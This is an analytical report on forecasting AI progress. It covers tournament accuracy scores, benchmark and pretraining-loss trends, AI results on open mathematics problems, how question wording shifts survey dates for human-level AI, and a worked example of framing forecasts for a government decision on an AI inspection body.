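If the tournament had asked, yes or no, whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the superforecasters' Brier score would have been 0.95 and the experts' 0.84. Both groups thought it unlikely, so both scores are far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

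The four questions were far from independent, because the same advance in language models raised all four results, so the evidence is closer to one large surprise than to four. If each figure is the chance the group gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the questions had been independent, all four of that forecaster's figures would be as low as the superforecasters' only about once in 600 tries, and as low as the experts' about once in 28.

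On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake.

| Quantity in 2024 | Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The superforecasters' hydrogen forecast was 40% too low, and their carbon capture forecast was 32 times too high. The carbon capture error looks so large partly because the industry is so small that one large plant opening late could change the total many times over.

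These results suggest that forecasters don't always underrate new technology, so technology forecasts shouldn't all be corrected in the same direction. They also make the experts' lead on AI less impressive, because the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. That helped them on AI but hurt them on hydrogen and carbon capture, so some of their lead may come from a habit of expecting fast change in their own subject.

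### Forecasters against simple rules

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, averaging 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the third percentile.

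Individual participants still failed to beat the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities that kept to their trends.

When events are unlikely, the no-change forecast will usually beat even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities over a short period. Suppose ten questions each ask about an event with a 3% chance. An ideal forecaster says 3% every time, and the no-change forecast says 0%. There is a 74% chance that none of the events happens, which gives the no-change forecast a perfect Brier score of 0 and the ideal forecaster 0.0009. If one event does happen, the ideal forecaster does better, scoring 0.095 against 0.100 (lower is better). A good forecaster of rare disasters should therefore usually expect to lose narrowly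 to the no-change forecast over two years. This does not excuse losing to it on slow-moving quantities, where a forecaster could have extended the trend.

The institute's comparison pools all the subjects, but the no-change forecast can't have won on the AI benchmarks. It leaves every score at its 2022 level, so it was further from the outcome than any forecast that expected some improvement. Trend extrapolation is harder to judge. The MATH test dated from 2021 and so had a very short history. The trend-error formula for technology costs implies that when a trend is estimated from only one past change, error in the estimated rate becomes the main source of forecast error after a year. The simple rules must have won overall mostly because of other subjects, so their win is no reason to forecast AI by assuming that nothing will change.

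Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. On AI, most participants were wrong in the same direction, so combining their forecasts could help only a little.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute sorted participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no meaningful differences between the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk were all close to zero.

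So short-run records can't settle the dispute between 1% and 6%. The result doesn't show that short-run skill is useless at long range, since none of the long-range forecasts has resolved. The test is also weak, because luck strongly affects scores over 38 questions, and random error in a measure shrinks its correlation with other measures. If a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). With 169 people, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, so a true correlation of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from chance.

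The tournament's original report found that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same forecasts for 2024, the results that year can't show which of them is right about 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't be tested soon. They point out that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only at long range, and overestimated how worried other people were. The same pattern could also arise without this bias, if people agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about what very capable AI would do. In a later study, the institute had 22 worried and sceptical participants search for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their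 views.

The risk figures depend on how the institute asked for them. When it surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even an effect one-hundredth as large on a logarithmic scale would change estimates by about 15%, and nobody had measured the effect on experts or superforecasters.

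The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question is clear because anyone can check what Bostrom has affirmed, but the answer depends on his opinion as well as the state of AI. If the answer is no, both groups will have excellent Brier scores, and the superforecasters' lead will be under 0.01.

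### Other scored forecasts of AI progress

An earlier forecasting exercise also underestimated AI progress on the MATH benchmark. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the real scores fell in "the far right tail" of the distributions given by both AI experts and superforecasters. The superforecasters, recruited through Hypermind, missed by the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. His exercise and the tournament used the same benchmark over nearly the same years, so they are not fully independent tests.

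In December 2021, Metaculus opened the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), with a deadline of 1 January 2025. The crowd's final median was 95.0%, close to the actual result of 94.8%, but by then almost the whole period had passed and the leading scores were public. A forecast from 2022 would better show how well the crowd could predict three years ahead.

Forecasts based on trends have been more accurate, at least over short periods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its original trend, this length doubled every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that four leading models of 2025 each reached the predicted length one to three months early. At that doubling rate, their task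 lengths were 10–35% longer than predicted.

An error of that size is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times. But the misses were all in one direction, as they would be if the rate had risen. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer doubling time at about 3.5 months. The older and newer rates are hard to tell apart over a few months, but they imply growth of 3.3 times and 11 times after one year, and of 11 times and 116 times after two.

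Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this kind of forecast more carefully on four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to the data available up to some point. They scored each curve's predictions for the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. On three of the measures, the best description was one line for ordinary language models and another for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

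Several of the curves did about equally well on each measure. They can agree over six months but differ greatly after five years, so a test with a maximum horizon of a year can't show which is best for long-range forecasts. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Other abilities may not have improved as fast.

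AI company leaders and other public figures often make the opposite error, predicting that AI will advance faster than it does. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and five is a tiny sample. Still, the one success concerned a test with a published marking scheme, while three of the four failures concerned AI's effects on work. Anyone who corrects for the tournament's underestimates by expecting everything about AI to arrive sooner could easily predict its effects on jobs too early.

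The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a panel that will repeatedly ask experts about AI progress. Repeated forecasts of the same events would let researchers compare accuracy on the same question at different time horizons. The 2022 tournament doesn't allow this because its participants stopped updating their forecasts.

### A trend that changed speed in 2026

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection, and the "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks and gets rewards for success. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

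*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to these figures, which cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate reduce loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Someone who extended the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within months, and more years of past data would only have made her more confident in the wrong rate.

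The size of the break is uncertain. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the lines (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape might be an artefact of measurement (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI also changed during the period how it splits text into units, and its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the jump.

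The cause of the fast progress is also disputed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the fast progress is partly catching up and should slow when the backlog runs out. If the speed instead comes from AI doing more of the research, it could continue or increase. The two explanations fit the 2026 data about equally well but imply very different forecasts for 2028.

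Anthropic's record somewhat supports the catch-up explanation. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

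Whether a forecaster sees a break depends on the measure she uses. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's shows a break to match the one in loss. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which made models much more capable between 2023 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss barely changed. A forecaster who extended the loss curve in those years would therefore have underestimated progress in capabilities. Extending the index in 2026, however, would have given her no warning of the change in loss.

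Even the growth rate of Epoch AI's index has changed abruptly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, finds that the index's slope roughly doubled once for OpenAI, in mid-to-late 2024, and once for Anthropic, in late 2025. The trend of the best model overall can then bend because a different company has taken the lead, so it is a poor guide to what any one company will do next.

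### A base rate that stopped working

Base rates can fail as abruptly as trends. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

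At the historical rate, fewer than one of the top 100 problems would be solved a year, so the chance of any particular one being solved within six months was below 0.5%. A forecaster who gave each problem that probability in the spring of 2026 would have had a Brier score of about 0.32, worse than always forecasting 50%. Even at the rate of the record year, two problems would have been solved in six months.

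The base rate failed because the process behind it changed. For decades, the rate reflected how many mathematicians worked on each problem and for how long. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in one day, after posing about 4,000 to one of its models. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. By choosing what to run, one company could now settle more problems in a day than mathematicians had settled in years, and the solutions no longer arrived independently of one another.

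Knowing which kinds of problem AI is good at would not have corrected the forecast. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's 372 results, and djbinder found a similar share among AI solutions to the 300 most discussed problems, slightly below the share in recent human work. A forecaster who expected AI to find mostly counterexamples, because they are easy to check, and kept the base rate for everything else would still have been wrong.

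Forecasters could have noticed the change before the largest results arrived. The leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of 2026, which was only about five months away. On 20 November, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, using internal Claude models. The tournament's participants gave the Olympiad result chances of 2.3% and 8.6% almost three years ahead. The later forecast also missed by a lot, though its horizon was more than four-fifths shorter, perhaps because most of the evidence about the new rate was only weeks or months old.

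Extrapolating from the new rate is no safer. At 32 problems every six months, AI would solve the other 68 in a little over a year. The remaining problems may be harder, since the models have presumably solved the most approachable ones first, though the models are also improving. Question-writers also now need to define "solved" carefully. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Within days, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. With results like these, a question that asks only whether a problem "will be solved by June" could resolve either way.

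## When will AI match people? How wording moves the answer

People who ask when AI will match humans may mean all jobs or most jobs, may or may not include physical work, and may mean what machines could do or what employers use them for. Forecasters have given dates from 2027 to 2164. Part of that spread comes from different views of how fast AI will improve, and part from differences in what the questions ask.

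### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15% of the people they contacted replied. Grace had led almost identical surveys in 2016 and 2022.

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of two questions. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". Both questions included instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think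 feasibility, not adoption".

| Question | Survey | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 |
| Every task | 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Every task | 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2016 | 97 | 2036 | 2138 |
| Every occupation | 2022 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 |
| Every occupation | 2023 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

In 2023 the researchers' forecast for full automation was 69 years later than their forecast for high-level machine intelligence. A consistent forecaster would expect full automation no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too.

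Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. The gap between the two wordings in the 2023 survey was larger than either change, and it was at least as large in the two earlier surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers. Only the question about tasks came with the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Some respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

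A third estimate is closer to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for every task and 93 for every occupation. The comparison is loose because the projection covers single areas of AI and assumes a constant rate of progress.

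The published dates also depend on how the researchers combined the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year when the average crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

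Suppose three people each expect AI to have a steady annual chance of matching people, and their cumulative probabilities reach 50% after 10, 20 and 200 years. The average of their cumulative probabilities reaches 50% after about 25 years. The median of their three dates is 20 years away, and the mean is 77.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

The same survey included a second experiment. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that machines would do every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups were describing the same kind of curve for the same event.

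The group given fixed probabilities put the 50% chance at 2040, 17 years away, and the group given fixed years put it at 2057, 34 years away. The 17-year gap also exceeds the 13 years by which the headline date moved between surveys. Fixed years produced later dates in 2016 and 2022 as well. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 2047 in the table is therefore a compromise that few respondents in either group may have agreed with.

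In a later AI Impacts *FAQ* about the surveys, Grace lists this inconsistency first among their limitations. The surveys can still show which way a group's views are moving if the wording stays the same, because its effect is roughly the same in each survey. But the effect of the wording does make the level of the forecasts doubtful.

### How descriptions change probabilities

Psychologists had found effects like these long before anyone surveyed AI researchers. In a study Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, one group of Stanford undergraduates estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of deaths in the United States, on average. Another group estimated the parts separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

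Tversky and Koehler's explanation, support theory, is that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. If *s*(A) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for A, the judged probability of A is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(not A))

Listing the parts of A brings more evidence to mind, so *s*(A) rises even though A hasn't changed. Listing the parts of "not A" has the opposite effect.

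This could explain some of the gap between tasks and occupations, though nobody has tested it on the survey. A single exception, such as surgeons or electricians, is enough to make "Not every occupation is automatable by 2060" true, and respondents had just been thinking about such exceptions. If the evidence for and against full automation had seemed equally strong beforehand, they would have judged its probability to be 50%. If thinking of surgeons then doubled the evidence against, their estimate would have fallen to 33%. Respondents who considered "every task" had no such list in front of them.

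Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related effect in 2005. In five studies, people who had to divide probability among a set of options tended to make the shares too equal. Bettors may do the same when an exchange lists many contracts on one event. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too.

Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that AI will match people before 2040. When answering a survey, she first gives every option an equal probability, then adjusts only halfway toward her belief. If the options are "before 2040" and "later", she starts at 50% and ends at 35%. If the options are "before 2040" and four later periods, she starts at 20% and stays there. If there are four periods before 2040 and one after, she starts at 80% and ends at 50%. The choice of options alone can therefore shift her answer by 30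 points.

Equal shares don't explain the late dates in the experiment with fixed years. The years 10, 20 and 40 divide the future into four periods, so equal shares would put a quarter of the probability in each and reach 50% after 20 years. The respondents reached 50% after 34 years. A pull towards equal shares would have made their dates earlier.

The conjunction error is the most relevant effect for questions with many conditions. A combination of events can never be more probable than any one of them alone, but it often seems so because the details make a story. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade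 Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the event was narrower. Tetlock's experts made a similar error with the detailed scenarios for Canada's break-up.

### Metaculus's lists of conditions

A forecasting question can make "matching people" less vague by listing tests an AI system must pass. Metaculus did this in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which sets a modest standard, and in a companion question about the first "general" AI system. Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, copies the companion question's conditions in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

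| Ability | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, using text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to | Average at least 90% on the MMLU test, with at least 75% in every subject |
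| Mathematics or programming | Match the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting in a world | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

In both questions a single unified system has to do everything. A chatbot and a separate game-playing program would not count together.

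The question can't resolve yes until AI has met all four conditions, so the probability of a yes by any date is no higher than the probability that AI has met the hardest condition by then. Suppose the chances of meeting the four by 2028 are 95%, 95%, 90% and 40%. The chance of meeting all of them is at most 40%, and about 32% if they are independent. Requiring one system to meet them all can only lower the probability further. A forecaster who follows chatbots closely but knows little about video games or robots therefore knows most about the conditions that have little effect on the forecast.

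The community's dates have moved a good deal.

| When | Weakly general AI | Middle half of the probability | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| About February 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 | – |
| About September 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to May 2030 | – |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | – | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | – |
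| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | November 2030 |

AI improved quickly from early 2025 to mid-2026, yet the Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI moved about two years later before coming partway back. The date for general AI, the harder standard, moved two and a half years earlier between October 2025 and the autumn of 2026. The two dates are now about three years apart, down from more than five and a half.

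Part of the slippage happens automatically as time passes. In February 2025, at least a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI was on that year, and when the year ended without a yes, that probability had to move to later dates. When someone opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the older Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025, and that date also passed with the question still open.

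The rest probably reflects the particular conditions. A bettor on the Manifold market explained a "no" bet by pointing to *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system rule, neither of which has much to do with whether AI is useful. The game condition also requires someone to run the test under the stated limit on play, and AI companies have little commercial reason to do that. A model could score very well on the SAT and still break the rule about training data, because developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes many practice exams. Better models don't help with that condition, and larger training sets make it harder to meet.

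Even a condition that sounds settled can be disputed. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute text chats picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Whether this counts as "reliably" passing the kind of test that would win the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs, depends on how long the conversation should last and how hard the judges should try. People could therefore agree on every fact in the experiment and still disagree about whether the condition was met.

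The conditions also don't match what people want to know. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation, argues that the general AI question is too strict because robots lag behind, so AI could do most remote work before it could assemble the model car. The review also finds the question too loose, since the conditions don't cover long projects or original scientific ideas, and an AI could meet all of them without being able to do most remote jobs. A headline that reports the Metaculus date as the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) leaves out both problems. Forecasters may also answer for "AGI" in general without checking the conditions, though nobody has measured how many do.

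### Leaving the answer to a judge

Question writers can avoid outdated conditions by letting a person judge the outcome. In the 2022 tournament on global risks, for example, experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Bostrom can ignore a test that has become obsolete, such as one based on an old video game.

The forecaster then has to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as AI progress. The probability of a yes is roughly the probability that AGI exists, multiplied by the probability that he would say so if it did. (He could also say so too early, which adds a little.) One expert might put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30% and the chance that Bostrom would then say so at 30%. Another might put the chance of AGI at 9% and feel certain that he would say so. Both would answer 9%, although the first thinks AGI is more than three times as likely.

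A forecasting question about AGI is less useful when its answer depends on the judgment of someone with something to gain. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the question resolved no. Either answer would have reflected OpenAI's contracts, legal advice and marketing as well as the model's abilities.

People can disagree about who should judge whether a system is AGI. The Manifold market on weak AGI was to resolve yes if "industry experts" agreed, and one user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Another market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, depends on whether its author feels comfortable calling the first system that meets the Metaculus conditions AGI. Its price implied a 76% chance that the conditions will fall short of what the author means by AGI, though only a handful of people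 seem to have traded in it.

### Disagreement about words and about the world

When two forecasts of human-level AI differ, it helps to know whether the forecasters disagree or just answered different questions. The AI researcher surveys assigned questions at random, so the groups were alike and almost all of the 69-year gap between their forecasts came from the questions.

Forecasts can also differ when two groups answer the same question. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under the Metaculus definition. By the autumn of 2026, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance by March 2028. The wording was the same, so the 20-year gap comes from differences between the groups and from four years of news. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, and 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.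 We can't tell from these dates how much each factor contributed.

Most comparisons are harder because both the respondents and the question wording change. The label "HLMI" alone has at least three meanings. For Grace and colleagues, it means doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, it means doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it means being better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work. The median forecast under that definition was 2030.

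Comparing how demanding the definitions are can still help show whether forecasters disagree about AI or only define AGI differently. In spring 2026, a panel forecast when AGI would arrive for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article on a Korean site, the panel defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost, and its median date was 2050. The AI Futures Project's definition covers every cognitive task, not just 90%, so on that count it should be met later, but its forecasters expected it 20 years sooner. The panel's cost limit would make its date later, but that limit alone would have to account for more than 20 years to explain the gap. Most of the gap is probably a real disagreement about AI, or about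 how quickly capable AI becomes cheap.

Lee's main subject is a forecast that can't be sorted in this way. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. When a prediction has several conditions, he judges it on all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so in a year people who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether he was right.

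People who agree on a definition of human-level AI can still disagree about when it will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025. They disagree largely about whether rising test scores mean AI will soon be able to take over AI research, and a year of test scores doesn't settle that.

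One of the survey's narrower questions already seems to have an answer, much earlier than the researchers expected. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Problems, by 2050. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A 50% date leaves room for an early arrival, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had also underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated it most, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

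The full wording of the survey question requires the AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". A strict reader could exclude the Riemann proof, depending on how much the Anthropic employee who worked on it with Claude contributed. Excluding it would probably delay the date by a few years at most, which leaves a gap of about 20 years that the wording can't explain.

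## Framing questions for AI strategy

Surveys of AI researchers produce estimated dates for human-level AI, but a government can seldom decide what to do from such a date. Forecasts are easier to use when the question-writer starts from a decision. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a government has to choose between funding an AI inspection body now and waiting until 2029. The case and its figures are invented, but past forecasts offer guidance at almost every step.

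### The decision and the probability that would change it

fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of an American intelligence tournament and a similar effort, which found that their forecasts were essentially ignored in the policy process. Forecasts are easy to ignore when they don't bear on a particular decision. On his blog, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a risk modeller who starts by finding the probability at which a decision would change, because people care about the chance of AI catastrophe only as it relates to specific decisions.

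Suppose the inspection body would cost $100 million a year and need two years to hire staff and get its legal powers. Inspections would begin in 2029 if the government funds it now, or in 2031 if the government waits two years. Acting now would cost an extra $200 million and add two years of inspections. The government mainly fears an AI incident that does $10 billion of damage, and its advisers think inspections would prevent one in five such incidents.

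If *p* is the probability of an incident in 2029 or 2030, the extra inspections save *p* × 0.2 × $10 billion on average. That equals the extra cost when *p* is 10%, so the government should act now if the probability is higher and wait if it is lower.

If inspections would prevent only one incident in ten, the threshold rises to 20%, so the advisers' guess about inspections matters as much as any forecast of the danger. The choice depends on the risk in 2029 and 2030, so forecasters don't need to estimate the risk by 2100. Forecasters who say 25% and 60% support the same choice, because both estimates are above the threshold.

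### What to measure

The government's underlying worry is probably broader, for example that AI is getting out of hand, and nobody can score a forecast of that. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) calls the gap between what we want to measure and what we can measure the problem of measurement. The paper was written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that ran a forecasting site called Foretell. Its solution is to use several measurable quantities for each broad idea. For tension between the United States and China, it used trade, visas, American public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

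When deciding on the inspection body, the government could count the AI incidents each year that do at least $1 million of damage, and the companies whose models the new law would cover. It should also look up how long comparable regulators took to carry out their first inspection. If set-up takes three years, the choice depends on the risk in 2030 and 2031 rather than in earlier years. GiveWell's experience with its grants suggests that people will underestimate how long set-up takes.

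Forecasting questions about test scores are easier to resolve than questions about damage, but they may have little to do with the decision a forecast is meant to inform. In 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the forecast but thought the definition too weak to matter much for policy. They would rather forecast economic and social effects, though they admit these are harder to define and measure.

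Questions about quantities are also more informative than yes-or-no questions about rare events, according to Chris Adams, one of two forecasters interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*. A year without a $10 billion incident is little evidence of whether a 5% forecast was sensible, but a count of 25 smaller incidents can show that a forecast of 60 was much too high.

Forecasters should estimate the total number of AI incidents before dividing it into fraud, hacking and accidents. In the Walmart competition, total sales were much easier to forecast than sales of single products. The advantage will be smaller for incidents, because a more capable generation of models could increase every kind at once. The forecasts for each kind should add up to the total. Tetlock's experts failed to ensure this when they forecast Canada's future in detail.

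### Horizons, ranges and a simple rule

Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from forecasts made less than a year ahead. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock tells Nathan Labenz that people can predict some things much further ahead if there is a strong scientific basis, as with climate change. There is no comparable theory of AI incidents, so the government should rely most on forecasts for 2027 and use wide ranges for 2030.

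Suppose there were 20 incidents of at least $1 million in 2026, and the number had grown by an average of 25% a year over the last five years. Past one-year forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 of the outcome four times out of five. If errors grow with the horizon as they do for technology costs, the range has to widen as follows.

| Year | Trend extrapolation | Range with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
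| 2027 | 25 | 17–38 |
| 2028 | 31 | 17–58 |
| 2030 | 49 | 18–132 |

A question writer who kept the one-year width for 2030 would use a range of 33–73, which has only a 40% chance of containing the outcome. Even the wider ranges may be unreliable if the trend changes speed, as it did for OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

The same counts can provide a simple rule for the rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scientists estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact partly from thousands of small ones. Suppose one incident in five does at least ten times the damage of the threshold it has passed, at every scale. Going from $1 million to $10 billion takes four such steps, so one incident in 625 would be that large. Trend extrapolation gives 39 incidents in 2029 and 49 in 2030. The chance that at least one of the 88 does $10 billion of damage is

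1 − (1 − 1/625)^88 = 13%

The cumulative risk from 2027 to 2030 is 21%, but 2027 and 2028 are irrelevant because inspections can't begin before 2029 under either plan.

At 13%, the rule narrowly favours acting now. If one incident in six passes each step, the estimate falls to 7%, and if one in four does, it rises to 29%. Among 20 past incidents, about three would exceed $10 million at the first ratio and five at the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The government has neither the physics nor the long record that support asteroid scientists' estimate of the ratio.

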